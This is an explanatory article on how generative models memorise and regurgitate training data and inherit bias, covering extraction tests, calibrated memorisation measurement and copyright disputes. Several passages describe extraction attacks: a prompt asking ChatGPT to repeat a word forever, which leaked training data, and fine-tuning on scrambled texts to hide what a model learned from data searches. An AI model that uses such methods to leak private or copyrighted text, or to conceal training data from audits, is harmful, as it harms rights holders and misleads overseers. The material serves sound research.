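# Copied text and inherited bias in generative models: what measurements show

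## What are regurgitation and inherited bias, and how does training produce them?

A generative model is a computer program that produces text, images, audio or video resembling a large collection of existing works, called its training data or corpus. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and image generators such as Stable Diffusion run on these models. Developers train a model with an automatic procedure that adjusts a very large set of numbers until the model's output resembles the training data.

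That procedure has two side effects that people have argued over in court and in research papers. Regurgitation occurs when a model outputs a near-exact copy of an item in the corpus, whether or not the user wanted one. In December 2023 the *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft over it, citing examples in which GPT-4 continued *Times* articles for hundreds of words almost unchanged. Inherited bias occurs when a model's output repeats prejudices and inequalities recorded in the corpus. For example, an image generator might draw a man nearly every time somebody asks for a chief executive.

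### Weights and next-token training

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they determine its outputs. GenLaw's *Glossary*, a reference list from a research centre on generative AI and law, describes a model that reports whether a temperature is above or below average for some place. Its only weight is the average temperature there. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) describes a model with two weights that predicts a company's sales from its advertising. It might start from a bad guess, sales = 2 × advertising + 5,000. The training procedure compares the guess with past figures and uses them to correct both weights, arriving at something like sales = 50 × advertising + 7,500. A modern neural network has billions of weights. They begin as random numbers, so the network's output is meaningless before training.

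A language model predicts the next token. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark, and 50 tokens are roughly 37 English words, though the ratio varies with the text. The Copyright Office illustrates the training procedure with a speech from *Pride and Prejudice* that begins "There are few people in England". Given "There are few", the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Austen's next word is "people", so the training program adjusts the model's weights slightly to make "people" more probable after those three words. It does the same for "in" after "There are few people", and so on to the end of the passage. Another book in the corpus has the line "There are few sights sadder than a ruined book", so training on that line adjusts the same weights to make "sights" more probable. Nobody has to label the text, because the correct answer at each step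 is the token that comes next.

The quantity that training tries to make small is the loss:

L = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is the token at position t, and p is the probability the model assigns to it given all the earlier tokens. The loss is zero only if the model assigns every xₜ a probability of 1.

Suppose a phrase occurs a hundred times in the corpus, followed by "she" 90 times and by "he" ten times. The total loss over those cases is lowest when the model gives "she" a probability of 90% and "he" a probability of 10%, so training pushes the model towards the proportions in the corpus. Now suppose a phrase occurs only once, as almost any run of thirty words from a novel does. It has only one continuation in the corpus, so the loss is lowest when the model gives that continuation a probability of 100%. The same training rule therefore favours matching the corpus's proportions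 in the first case and copying its text in the second. Real models fall well short of this ideal, because even a very large model may be much smaller than its corpus, and much of what models learn is common to many examples.

AI companies tend to say that a model's weights contain "patterns" or "statistical correlations", implying that these are different from texts. Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024) argue in *The Files are in the Computer* that this contrast is misleading, because a pattern can have any degree of detail. Patterns include the fact that every frame of 4K video is 3,840 pixels wide, and the fact that "regarded" follows "widely" in the first sentence of Douglas Adams's *The Restaurant at the End of the Universe*. A model with enough patterns as detailed as the second contains the whole book. General knowledge and particular passages overlap in the same weights, with no index for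 looking up a passage, so researchers mostly infer what a model has memorised from its output.

### Sampling and post-training

A trained language model produces a probability for each token in its vocabulary. A separate sampling procedure picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. Cooper and Grimmelmann imagine a model trained on many fairy tales that gives "time" a 95% probability after "once upon a". Some of the rest might go to "midnight", because Poe's "The Raven" opens that way. The simplest procedure always picks the most probable token. Most deployed systems draw at random in proportion to the probabilities, after adjusting them with a setting called temperature. A temperature of T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. If "midnight" had the remaining 5%, a temperature of 2 would lower "time" to about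 81%, and a temperature of 0.5 would raise it to 99.7%.

A model reproduces a passage word for word only if it samples the right token every time, so the per-token probabilities multiply. If each token has a 99% chance of being right, a 50-token passage comes out intact about 61% of the time. At 95% the figure is 8%, and at 50% it is less than one in a quadrillion. A long exact match is therefore very unlikely to be luck, but the text may be predictable rather than memorised. An alphabetical list of the American states, for example, is easy to continue whatever page it came from. Ruling out this explanation requires a comparison with similar text that the model never saw.

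Changing the temperature changes how often a model outputs a memorised passage, but it does not change the model's weights. Cooper and Grimmelmann compare this to a jukebox that plays the chosen record half the time and otherwise plays nothing. The record is in the machine either way. They do not count every non-zero probability as memorisation, however, because a model that emitted random tokens would have some minute chance of producing *A Tale of Two Cities* without having memorised anything.

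After the initial training on the corpus, developers train the model further so that it follows instructions and avoids unwanted outputs. This post-training makes a program that continues text behave like a chatbot, but it can hide memorised text without removing it. In 2023 a team led by Google DeepMind asked ChatGPT 3.5 to repeat a single word forever. The model repeated the word for a while, then produced other text, some of it copied from the training data. It produced training data at a rate 150 times higher than in its normal behaviour.

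There is little evidence on the later stages of training. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, cites one study, from 2024, on reinforcement learning from human feedback, a form of post-training in which people's preferences steer the model. The code-writing models in that study retained most of the examples they had memorised in an earlier round of fine-tuning, and showed little sign of memorising the data used in this stage. It is an open question whether the same holds for prose.

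### Memorisation, regurgitation, extraction and reconstruction

People in the copyright debate have used "memorisation" to mean several things. Cooper and Grimmelmann propose definitions that depend on whether one is talking about a model's weights or an output.

**Memorisation** is a property of a model's weights. A model has memorised an item if someone could, by any means, recover from it a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that item. The DeepMind team's trick made ChatGPT 3.5 output a biography of the novelist Holly Black, among other texts. The model had memorised the biography during training, before anyone knew of a prompt that would reveal it.

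**Regurgitation** occurs when a model outputs a near-exact copy of text from its training data. When given the start of a *Times* investigation into New York's taxi trade, GPT-4 continued the article nearly word for word for several paragraphs. It dropped "signature" from "signature yellow cabs", wrote "medallions" where the newspaper had "cabs", and skipped a couple of sentences.

**Extraction** is regurgitation that a user deliberately causes. Researchers gave Stable Diffusion the prompt "Ann Graham Lotz", a name from a caption in its training data, and the model produced a grainier, slightly shifted copy of the photograph with that caption.

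**Reconstruction** covers every way of getting the copy out, including ways that bypass prompting. Someone who worked the Lotz photograph out of the file of weights, without running the image generator at all, would have reconstructed it. No dependable method of that sort exists yet. The analogy Cooper and Grimmelmann offer is the papyrus scrolls that Vesuvius buried in 79 CE, which scholars have lately begun to read by tomography, without unrolling them. The writing was there all along. (The word has a rival use: *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, a paper from the research group EleutherAI, applies "reconstruction" to a model's completion of inherently predictable text.)

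Some outputs that look like copying fall outside all four definitions. When a user asked OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 3 for Darth Vader having a bicycle accident in the English town of Telford, it produced a recognisable Vader. No such picture existed to copy, so the model had combined things it had learned separately. A film studio might still object, because copyright can protect a character as well as a particular image.

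Researchers also disagree about how much a successful extraction proves. Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright*, accept that the weights carry information about the training data, but deny that recovering a work from a model shows that the model holds a copy of it. They point out that the person extracting the work contributes knowledge and effort. Tests on *The Great Gatsby*, for example, prompt the model with passages from the book. An expert may be able to recover a deleted file from a hard drive, and in their view extraction tests cannot distinguish such a drive from one that stores the file openly. This argument seems strongest when the prompt is long and the recovered passage is short. It is weaker for the Lotz photograph, because a three-word prompt cannot specify a picture's lighting and framing. Courts have disagreed about whether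 a model that has memorised a work is itself legally a "copy".

### Text that a system fetches

Many chatbots now search the web before they answer. In this method, called retrieval-augmented generation, the system fetches a document and adds it to the model's input with the user's question before the model writes its reply. The reply may reproduce whole paragraphs of the document, but PPC Land, a trade news site, notes that this process doesn't require memorisation.

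An experiment by Cooper and Grimmelmann shows why the distinction matters. They gave ChatGPT the opening monologue of *Star Trek: The Next Generation* and told it to repeat the text, which it did. It was equally good at repeating a parody written for the occasion, about spice and the recipes of the "Starlight Diner". Repeating text from the input is no evidence about what the weights contain. A test for memorisation must therefore ensure that the system is not looking the text up.

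The two routes also lead to different legal claims. Regurgitation from the weights raises questions about the corpus and the model, while reproduction of fetched text raises questions about the crawler and the product. CNN's May 2026 complaint against the search company Perplexity, which covers more than 17,000 works, is of the second kind. It describes a browser assistant reproducing a paywalled article while the subscription prompt was still on the screen. According to the law firm Sidley's summary, *Generative AI Meets Copyright Scrutiny*, the Copyright Office also holds that retrieval needs to be considered separately from training.

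### Historical bias

"The data is biased" can mean several things, and the remedies differ. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) separates the possible sources of bias. One of these, historical bias, arises even when the data is "perfectly measured and sampled", because the data accurately describes a world that is itself biased.

An earlier version of the paper, Suresh and Guttag's *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (2019), gives the example that women made up 5% of Fortune 500 chief executives in 2018. A corpus with one correctly captioned portrait of each of the 500 would accurately record who held those jobs that year. By the reasoning about loss above, an image model trained on it would do best by showing a man 19 times in 20 when prompted for a "chief executive". The model would apply that year's proportion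 to any request for a chief executive, including one from a teacher who wants a picture for a careers leaflet.

Unrepresentative sampling is a different fault. About 45% of the pictures in ImageNet, a widely used collection of 1.2 million labelled images, came from the United States, compared with 1% from China and 2.1% from India. A classifier trained on it was worse at recognising bridegrooms in photographs from Pakistan or India. In this case the corpus does not match the world, so more photographs from the underrepresented countries should help, whereas more portraits of actual Fortune 500 executives would not change the nineteen-in-twenty rule.

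Two imagined colleagues in a paper by Suresh and Guttag illustrate why collecting more data is not a general cure for bias. One finds that her model misses heart attacks in women, and it improves when she adds data from more female patients. The other has a hiring model that rates women lower. He adds more women too, but nothing changes because the model learns from human ratings, and the new ratings come from the same source as the old ones. Strictly, the hiring model's problem is a fault in the labels, not historical bias.

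Language models have a further complication, because their training text records what people wrote, whether or not it was true. A perfect scan of a 1950s newspaper accurately reproduces the newspaper, including any false claims it printed about women. Next-token training rewards a model for predicting those claims as well as the facts.

### Checking a copy and judging a bias

The taxi article and the imagined portraits both arise because the training loss rewards the model for staying close to its corpus. The model stays close to a single item in the taxi article and to a distribution in the portraits, so the two need very different measurements.

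Anyone who has the original can compare a suspected copy with it and count the changes. People may disagree about how many changes a near-verbatim match allows, but a researcher can state a limit that others can apply. One copied article is enough to show that a model has regurgitated. Bias is visible only across many outputs, so a single picture of a male executive does not show that a model is biased.

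Whether a count shows bias also depends on the standard it is compared with. Suppose a generator draws a hundred chief executives and ten are women. That is double the Fortune 500 share in 2018, but only a fifth of what an even split would give. Suresh and Guttag think the data cannot determine which standard to use, and that the people affected should have a part in the choice. They note that Google had changed its image results for "CEO" to show a higher proportion of women. A researcher can also use the training data as the standard and test for bias amplification, meaning that the output is more skewed than the comparable training data. A model that draws men 95% of the time would pass this test if men made up 95% of the comparable training data.

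## How can a memorised passage be told from a predictable one?

Most research on memorisation starts by testing whether a model can continue a known text word for word. A model may pass this test because it has memorised the text or because the text is easy to guess, and much of the recent argument is about how to rule out guessing.

### The 50-token test

The standard test for memorisation is called discoverable extraction. A researcher takes 100 consecutive tokens from the training data and prompts the model with the first 50, the prefix. The model then generates 50 tokens, choosing the most probable one at every step (greedy decoding). The researcher counts the passage as extracted only if all 50 match the rest of the original passage, the suffix. Running the test on thousands of passages gives an extraction rate. According to *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight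 language models* (2025), this is the standard measure both in research and in the reports that developers publish with new models.

The lengths are a convention. Some researchers have used prompts of up to 500 tokens, and others have used 32 tokens for both the prompt and the suffix. A 50-token suffix is long enough to make a chance match rare in ordinary prose, but not in a software licence.

Greedy decoding keeps the test's computing needs low, but it also makes the test miss some memorised passages. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from Pythia 12B, an open model with 12 billion weights. The model ranked the correct token first for each of the first 36 tokens of one suffix, but ranked the 37th correct token second. Greedy decoding therefore chose the wrong token, and the output diverged from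 the original. Given the correct 37th token, the model would have completed the passage, because it ranked every later correct token first. When the model instead drew at random from its 40 most probable tokens at each step, the whole suffix had a 16.2% chance of appearing. The standard test records a failure here, although a user who kept asking would see the suffix after about six tries on average.

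### Counting tries

Hayes and colleagues therefore replace the pass-or-fail result with p, the probability of the whole suffix, and call the method probabilistic extraction. As before, the per-token probabilities multiply:

p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

A researcher can find p with one run instead of thousands by feeding the whole true passage into the model and reading off the probability it assigned to each actual next token.

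If the tries are independent, the chance that n of them all miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of seeing the passage at least once is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the chance p of generating the passage in one try is 0.001, a thousand tries give a 63% chance of seeing it at least once. A 95% chance takes about 2,995 tries, the number n at which (0.999)ⁿ falls to 0.05. When p is small, a 95% chance takes about 3/p tries.

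How much training text a model appears to leak depends on how many tries it gets. Hayes and colleagues tested Pythia 2.8B on 10,000 emails from the energy company Enron that were in its training data. Greedy decoding extracted 1.3% of them, while random sampling with unlimited tries could reach 9.04%. The rate was close to zero when the requirement was near-certain success in fewer than ten tries. Models can also rank differently under the two methods. Pythia 1B had a higher greedy rate than a similar model, GPT-Neo 1.3B, but a lower sampling rate at every number of tries.

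With enough tries, a model might produce almost any text, even text it was not trained on. Hayes and colleagues checked this with 10,000 emails from a spam collection that were not in Pythia's training data. With 500,000 tries, 0.3% of these emails had at least a 90% chance of appearing, compared with 4.4% of the Enron emails, which were in the training data. The gap is large, but some of it may come from other differences between spam and office email.

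### Near-verbatim matches

Tests that require an exact match also miss copies with trivial changes. As Cooper and Grimmelmann point out, a copy fails if a single token differs. GPT-4's version of the *Times* taxi article, with "medallions" in place of "cabs", would fail whenever the suffix included the changed word.

A near-verbatim test allows a stated number of edits, where one edit inserts, deletes or replaces one token. One recent choice is a limit of five edits in a 50-token suffix. Too many suffixes lie within five edits of the original for anyone to add up all their probabilities. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) instead uses beam search, which extends many partial continuations at once, keeps the most probable and drops the rest. Adding up the probabilities of the surviving continuations within the limit gives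 a lower bound on the true total, since the dropped ones could only have raised it.

### Prompts that contain the answer, and matches that are too short

A high success rate in reproducing training data may have nothing to do with memorisation. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, scaled up the *Star Trek* demonstration described earlier. They gave OLMo 2 32B Instruct, an open chat model, 3,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and told it to repeat each one exactly. It reproduced 70.1% of them. It also reproduced 70.6% of 3,000 Wikipedia passages from after its training ended, because in both cases it was copying from the prompt.

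A subtler method can fail in the same way. In 2024 Avi Schwarzschild and colleagues proposed counting a sentence as memorised if a computer search can find a shorter prompt, usually gibberish, that makes the model produce it. They found such a prompt for the hockey player Wayne Gretzky's line "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take". Cooper and colleagues applied a version of the method to Llama 2 13B and also found a prompt for Gretzky's line. They then found one for a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after that model's training ended. The 22-token prompt for Brunson's 23-token remark included "allowed", "worst", "think" and "possible scenario", which all appear in the remark.

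This refutation is weakened by the fact that Cooper and colleagues had to relax the definition of success. They required an average probability of 90% per token, which gives the model only about a 9% chance of producing the whole 23-token remark. Still, they applied the same rule to both quotations, and it did not distinguish the quotation the model could have memorised from the one it could not have.

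Very short matches are weak evidence of memorisation, even when the prompt is clean. Cooper and colleagues prompted the base version of OLMo 2 32B (before post-training) with 50 tokens from each Wikipedia passage and checked whether its greedy continuation matched the original at every length from 1 to 50 tokens. The model got the next token right for 65% of the training passages and 58% of the unseen ones. Both rates fell as the required match grew longer, and the rate for unseen passages fell faster.

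Both problems arise in a dispute over *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, a 2026 study that reported extracting large portions of copyrighted books from fine-tuned models. The study prompted the models with detailed plot summaries of the passages it was looking for, and counted matches as short as five words. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, calls the procedure invalid because a model might rebuild a five-word phrase from the summary and the study ran no test on unseen books. The study removed runs of five words that appeared in both prompt and output, but a model could still assemble a phrase from words scattered through the summary. Cooper wrote the note after current and prospective plaintiffs asked about using the study in court. The models may still have memorised the books, but without a test on unseen books, nobody can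 tell how much of the reported overlap reflects memorisation.

### The matched comparison

Cooper and colleagues propose a four-step procedure in which every claim of memorisation should rest on a comparison with similar text that was not in the model's training data.

1. Choose the passages to test, called candidates.
2. Choose N controls, which are passages from the same kind of source, in the same format and of the same length, but absent from the training data. A passage that differs only slightly from something in the training data cannot serve as a control.
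3. Score every candidate and control in exactly the same way, with the same model, kind of prompt and sampling procedure. The score is usually the passage's probability p.
4. Set a threshold from the controls' scores, and call a candidate memorised only if it scores above the threshold.

The threshold depends on how many false positives the researcher will accept. For each candidate, the researcher calculates a conformal p-value, which is a different quantity from the passage's probability:

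p-value = (1 + number of controls scoring at least as high as the candidate) / (N + 1)

Let α be the highest acceptable false-positive rate. A candidate passes if its p-value is at most α. The same rule can be written as a threshold:

K = floor(α(N + 1))

Here "floor" means rounding down to a whole number. The threshold is the K-th highest control score, and a candidate passes only if it scores above that threshold.

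With 19 controls and an α of 10%, K is 0.10 × 20 = 2, so the second-highest control score sets the threshold. If the three highest control scores are 0.04, 0.01 and 0.003, the threshold is 0.01. A candidate scoring 0.02 has one control above it, which gives a p-value of 2/20, or 10%, and it passes. A candidate scoring 0.005 has two controls above it and a p-value of 15%, so the researcher makes no claim about it. With an α of 5%, K falls to 1 and a candidate has to score higher than every control. With an α of 1%, K rounds down to zero, so 19 controls are too few for any candidate to pass.

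The rule works because, if a candidate were an unseen passage picked in the same way as the controls, its score would be equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. It would therefore land in the top two 10% of the time. This holds for any distribution of scores, provided the controls are comparable.

The guaranteed false-positive rate applies to one candidate passage at a time, averaged over the sets of controls a researcher might have drawn. At a rate of 0.1%, testing 5,000 unseen passages would still produce about five false positives on average. A passage that fails the test may still be memorised, because another prompt might bring it out.

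Comparing candidates with controls handles the "repeat after me" prompt without a special rule. With that prompt, controls score as highly as candidates, so the threshold rises and the apparent evidence of memorisation disappears. The comparison also partly answers the objection from Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues that the person extracting a work contributes to the result, because the controls receive the same kind of help. It does not address their legal point that recovering a work does not prove the model holds a copy.

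### Ten tokens and fifty tokens of Wikipedia

Cooper and colleagues tried the method on the base version of OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public. The candidates were 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries dated between January 2021 and December 2023, when the training data ends. The controls were 5,000 passages from entries dated 2024. Every prompt was 50 tokens long, and the model used greedy decoding.

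| Length of suffix | Training passages reproduced | False-positive floor |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

The floor is the rate at which the same test flags text that the model cannot have memorised. At 10 tokens it is about a quarter of the rate for training passages, so testing only training passages would considerably overstate memorisation. This comparison doesn't show which matching passages were merely predictable. At 50 tokens the floor is almost zero, and comes from a single control passage that the model reproduced, which turned out to contain text from before 2024.

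Greedy decoding gives only a yes-or-no result for each passage, so Cooper and colleagues also scored the passages by probability, accepting a false-positive rate of 0.1%. They used 5,000 control passages that the model had never seen, so the threshold was the fifth-highest control score (floor(0.001 × 5,001) = 5). For 10-token suffixes the threshold was 0.95, because the model gave several controls a probability close to 1. For 50-token suffixes it was about nine in a million. After subtracting the false-positive rate, they found that the model had memorised 1.06% of the passages by the 10-token test and 2.64% by the 50-token test, even though the longer test produced far fewer raw matches.

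The choice of controls could bias these figures in either direction. Articles from 2024 may cover people and events that are new to the model, which would make them harder to predict and the threshold too low. Cooper and colleagues accept that some mismatch can remain however carefully a researcher chooses the controls. Controls that contain text from before the cutoff can make the threshold too high. At the strictest setting, a candidate must beat every control, so a few such passages can change the estimate greatly. Cooper and colleagues found 12 among the 5,000 controls, and removing them raised the estimate at that setting from 0.44% to 3.06%.

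### *The Da Vinci Code* and the limits of sampling

A copyright case usually concerns a particular book, so a sample of passages from many sources is less useful. Cooper and colleagues compared two Dan Brown novels from the same series. *The Da Vinci Code* was in the training data of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, and *The Secret of Secrets* came out in 2025, after that training data ends. They slid a 100-token window along each book in small, overlapping steps and calculated the model's probability of producing the last 50 tokens given the first 50. They then removed passages in the newer book that quoted older material, took the highest remaining probability in that book and rounded it up to the next power of ten, which gave a threshold of 10⁻²¹.

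The threshold is so small because it is the product of 50 token probabilities, typically about 38% each. Even the most predictable stretch of Brown's new prose scored roughly no higher than this. In *The Da Vinci Code*, suffixes scoring above the threshold covered 68.5% of the text, and Cooper and colleagues count that share as memorised.

The figure has no false-positive rate, because overlapping windows from one book are not independent samples and the threshold depends on the best score in a single control book. However, 55.6% of the book still qualified with a threshold 100,000 times higher, so the finding does not depend on the exact cutoff. The method also doesn't flag every book in the training data. In Joseph Finder's thriller *Killer Instinct*, only one window exceeded that book's threshold.

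Most of this memorised text would never appear in practice. A passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ needs about 3 × 10²¹ tries for a 95% chance of appearing. At a thousand tries a second, that would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. Cooper and colleagues chose 100,000 as an example of a realistic number of tries. With that many, a user could expect to obtain 12.3% of the novel verbatim, or 18.7% with up to five edits per suffix.

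They therefore propose a narrower definition of extractable memorisation, with two conditions:

- The passage's score beats a threshold set by matched text that the model has not seen.
- A fixed procedure produces the passage within a stated number of tries, with a stated high probability such as 95%.

Under this definition, 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* is memorised and 12.3% is extractably memorised, word for word, in 100,000 tries. The larger figure matters more to a plaintiff arguing that the weights contain a copy, and the smaller one to somebody asking what users could obtain. Both figures depend on the method. Using beam search, which took about as much computation as 20 random tries per passage, Cooper and colleagues recovered 10.4% of the novel verbatim, including 1.8% of the book that 100,000 random tries would probably have missed.

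### Text the model never saw

Some researchers doubt that extraction is good evidence of memorisation. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 1.6 billion weights on 33.6 billion tokens of web pages. They found about 150,000 passages that it could complete exactly when given 25 tokens and asked for the next 25. They then deleted every exact copy of those passages from the training data and trained a new model from scratch, which could still complete as many as 40% of them.

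Many of the surviving passages were boilerplate. One described the Irish McSweeney family on a surname-history website that uses almost the same wording for the English Ragsdale family. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the experiment on a small OLMo model, and many of the passages that model completed were also software licences and other standard text.

Liu and colleagues searched the original training data for a random sample of the surviving passages and found a near-duplicate of each one. They then filtered more aggressively, deleting any stretch of text that shared five or more consecutive tokens with a target passage. About 1% of the passages still survived, and these were increasingly simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals.

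They also showed that someone could exploit the gap deliberately. They took texts too recent for existing models to have seen, including a *New York Times* article about the sprinter Noah Lyles, and made up to 2,000 scrambled versions of each. Some versions had as many as half their tokens replaced with random ones, and others had capital and small letters swapped at random. After brief fine-tuning only on scrambled versions, several models could complete the original. A developer could therefore search the training data for a passage and find no match, even though the model had learned the passage from that data.

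In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) argue that producing a passage does not prove a model memorised it. The right prompt can make a model produce almost any string, and a model that can add will correctly answer a sum it has never seen. They propose measuring memorisation by compression, since the better a model predicts a passage, the fewer bits it takes to store the passage using that model. They count only the saving beyond what a reference model already provides, and treat the reference model's share as general knowledge. If a passage takes 100 bits with the reference model and 20 with the model under test, the tested model has memorised 80 bits of it.

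This is similar to a matched comparison, since both methods subtract a baseline of predictability. One difference is that Morris and colleagues' reference model for ordinary text is larger and was trained on a wider collection that includes the same passages. It may have memorised some of them, in which case the method would undercount memorised text.

Cooper and colleagues reply that a near-duplicate of a training passage is, for practical purposes, training data. They argue that a model that completes a passage after being trained on an almost identical one has memorised something, so the result is not a counterexample. They add that the failure of one extraction procedure does not discredit a properly calibrated claim based on another.

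The reply seems right about the 40%, where Liu and colleagues' own search found the near-duplicates. Cooper and colleagues are less fair in saying that the earlier work did not remove near-duplicates, because the five-token filter must have removed a great many. But most of what remained was predictable patterns, and matched controls would expose those, as they would expose Morris and colleagues' sums. The two sides agree more than their papers suggest, and Percy Liang of Stanford is an author of both papers.

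Even when extraction can show that a model learned a passage from its training data, it can't show which copy the model learned from. If other websites have reprinted a newspaper article, a model that reproduces it may never have been trained on the newspaper's own page.

### Membership inference

Membership inference, a related family of methods, tests whether a particular text was in the training data. The text doesn't have to appear in the model's output, so these methods might detect memorisation that no prompt brings out. Cooper and colleagues describe their test as a form of membership inference that compares different texts under one model. In the strongest traditional methods, researchers instead train many reference models, some with a particular text and some without it, and see which group the model under test resembles on that text.

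Comparing a model with reference models controls for how predictable the particular text is, which is useful when no good matched text exists. It is also expensive, and the reference models must be trained in a similar way to the original. With 256 reference models, a simple ranking cannot establish a false-positive rate below about 0.4%. Researchers who report lower rates assume a shape for the distribution of scores.

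The evidence so far is discouraging for large language models. Morris and colleagues estimate that GPT-style models can store about 3.6 bits per weight. At that rate, a model with 8 billion weights could hold roughly 3.6 gigabytes, while its training text might run to 7 terabytes. They predict that most modern models have trained on too much data for membership inference to tell reliably whether an average passage was in the training data. Liu and colleagues cite several studies that found flaws in evaluations of these methods. A common flaw is that the seen and unseen texts come from different distributions. If all the unseen texts are newer, for example, a program can sort the two groups by the dates and names in them without using the model.

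Even a reliable positive result would show only that the model had trained on a text. That could matter in a dispute over unlicensed training, but it would not show that anyone could extract the text from the model.

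## Why are some passages memorised and others not?

Llama 3.1 70B trained on both *The Da Vinci Code* and *Killer Instinct*, but memorised about two-thirds of the first book and almost nothing of the second. The best-supported explanation for differences like this is that a model is far more likely to memorise text that occurs many times in its corpus. The size of the model, the kind of text and the stage of training also matter. The prompt changes how much memorised text a test can find, but has no effect on the weights.

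### Repetition

Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, described the relationships that most later work has tested. They prompted GPT-Neo, a family of open models with 125 million to 6 billion weights, with passages from its training corpus. The share of passages they could extract rose log-linearly with the number of copies in the corpus, the size of the model and the length of the prompt. Each tenfold increase in any one of these factors added roughly as many percentage points as the previous one.

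The effect of copies on memorisation is hard to measure in a natural corpus, because text that people repeat often differs from text that they don't. Carlini and colleagues found that T5, another family of models, memorised passages with 138 to 158 copies more than passages with 159 to 196. The first group consisted mainly of blank space.

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by randomly choosing which passages to insert into a corpus and how many copies of each, from 0 to 256. They trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights on either 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. More copies led to stronger memorisation, but the same number of copies had less effect in the larger corpus. Memorisation therefore depends on how common a passage is relative to the rest of the training data.

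Models can memorise very long passages if the training data contains enough copies. Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Fragility in LLMs*, mixed excerpts from out-of-copyright books into a corpus of 83 billion tokens, repeating some more often than others. They gave a model with 8 billion weights the first 50 tokens of each excerpt. It reproduced the next 8,000 tokens (about 5,900 words) perfectly for 46 of the 500 excerpts that occurred 32 times and 248 of the 500 that occurred 128 times. None of their models reproduced even 50 tokens of an excerpt that occurred fewer than eight times.

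Copies don't have to be exact to contribute to memorisation, as the experiment with scrambled news articles showed. In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) fine-tuned a model on ten copies of various 100-token sequences. They measured memorisation by how often a membership test ranked a sequence from the training data above an unseen one, where guessing would give 50%. The result was 59% for a single copy, 90% for ten exact copies, and 87% when nine of the ten copies had four tokens replaced. In the Pile, GPT-Neo's training corpus, almost 30% of repeated sequences had at least one near-copy of this kind, so counting only exact copies can understate how often a model was trained on a text.

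### Model size and prompt length

In Carlini and colleagues' main test, a tenfold increase in model size raised the extraction rate by 19 percentage points. The sample deliberately over-represented repeated passages, so the rates are much higher than for ordinary text. Larger models also predict unseen text better, so Carlini and colleagues ran the same test on GPT-2, which had trained on a different corpus. It completed about 6% of the passages, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size. In Wei and colleagues' experiment, the larger model also memorised more at the same number of copies.

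Model size does not reliably predict how much a model memorises when the models come from different families. An OPT model with 66 billion weights memorised a smaller share of the Pile than the smallest GPT-Neo, which has 125 million. OPT's developers had removed duplicates from its training corpus, and that corpus only partly overlapped with the Pile. Carlini and colleagues could not tell which of these two differences explained the result.

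Longer prompts also raised the extraction rate, from 33% with 50 tokens to 65% with 450 for the largest GPT-Neo model. Xu and colleagues found that the effect of length depends on where in the training excerpt the prompt begins. When it began at the start, their smaller models recalled less as the prompt got longer. When it began 64 or 128 tokens in, recall dropped sharply, and longer prompts helped but never made up the loss. They think the models rely on the first tokens of an excerpt to retrieve the rest. The effect may be weaker for a famous book, because a corpus can contain many copies of it cut at different points.

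### The kind of text

Distinctive text takes more information to store, which may make it harder to memorise even though nothing else in the corpus competes with it. *Memorization in Language Models through the Lens of Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) compared passages by a measure of structural complexity, and found that models of every size memorised complex passages less than simple ones when there were few copies. With 10 to 100 copies, the pattern reversed slightly for small models.

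A book's fame seems to matter mostly because famous books have more copies in the training data. Wei and colleagues inserted passages from popular and unpopular books in equal numbers, expecting models to memorise the popular ones better because other web pages discuss them. Their smaller model showed no noticeable difference and their larger one only a slight one.

Some passages stay in a model's weights after very few copies. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*. They measured how closely the change each training step makes to the weights matches the direction that would make a given passage more probable. A score of 1 means full agreement, 0 means no relation, and a negative score means the step undoes earlier learning. When the model was training on the passage itself, the score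 was 0.3 to 0.4 for memorised passages with more than five copies, about 0.25 for memorised passages with fewer, and about 0.18 for passages the model had not memorised.

The two memorised groups differed more in how training on other text affected them. This training tended to undo the learning of the frequent passages, so they needed repetition to stay memorised. On average, it had almost no effect on the rare ones. The analysis used only 32 passages per group and simulated the training steps, so it is better evidence for the mechanism than for how common it is.

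### The stage of training

Models also forget passages they were trained on. When Wei and colleagues inserted passages only in the first quarter of training, the finished model had not memorised them. Inserting the same passages only in the last quarter led to more memorisation than spreading them evenly across training.

*The Impact of Training Order on Memorization and Forgetting* (Leybzon, 2024) followed 1.2 million short sequences through 112 checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) of OLMo 7B. Of these sequences, 3.7% could be completed by at least one checkpoint, but only 2.19% by the final model. The model lost the ability to complete some sequences and later regained it. Every checkpoint after the untrained one completed the same 0.09%. This is weak evidence that early memories last, because the earliest of these checkpoints had processed only about 1% of the training text and had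 probably not yet seen most of those sequences. Many of the longest-lasting examples, especially contact details, followed a template.

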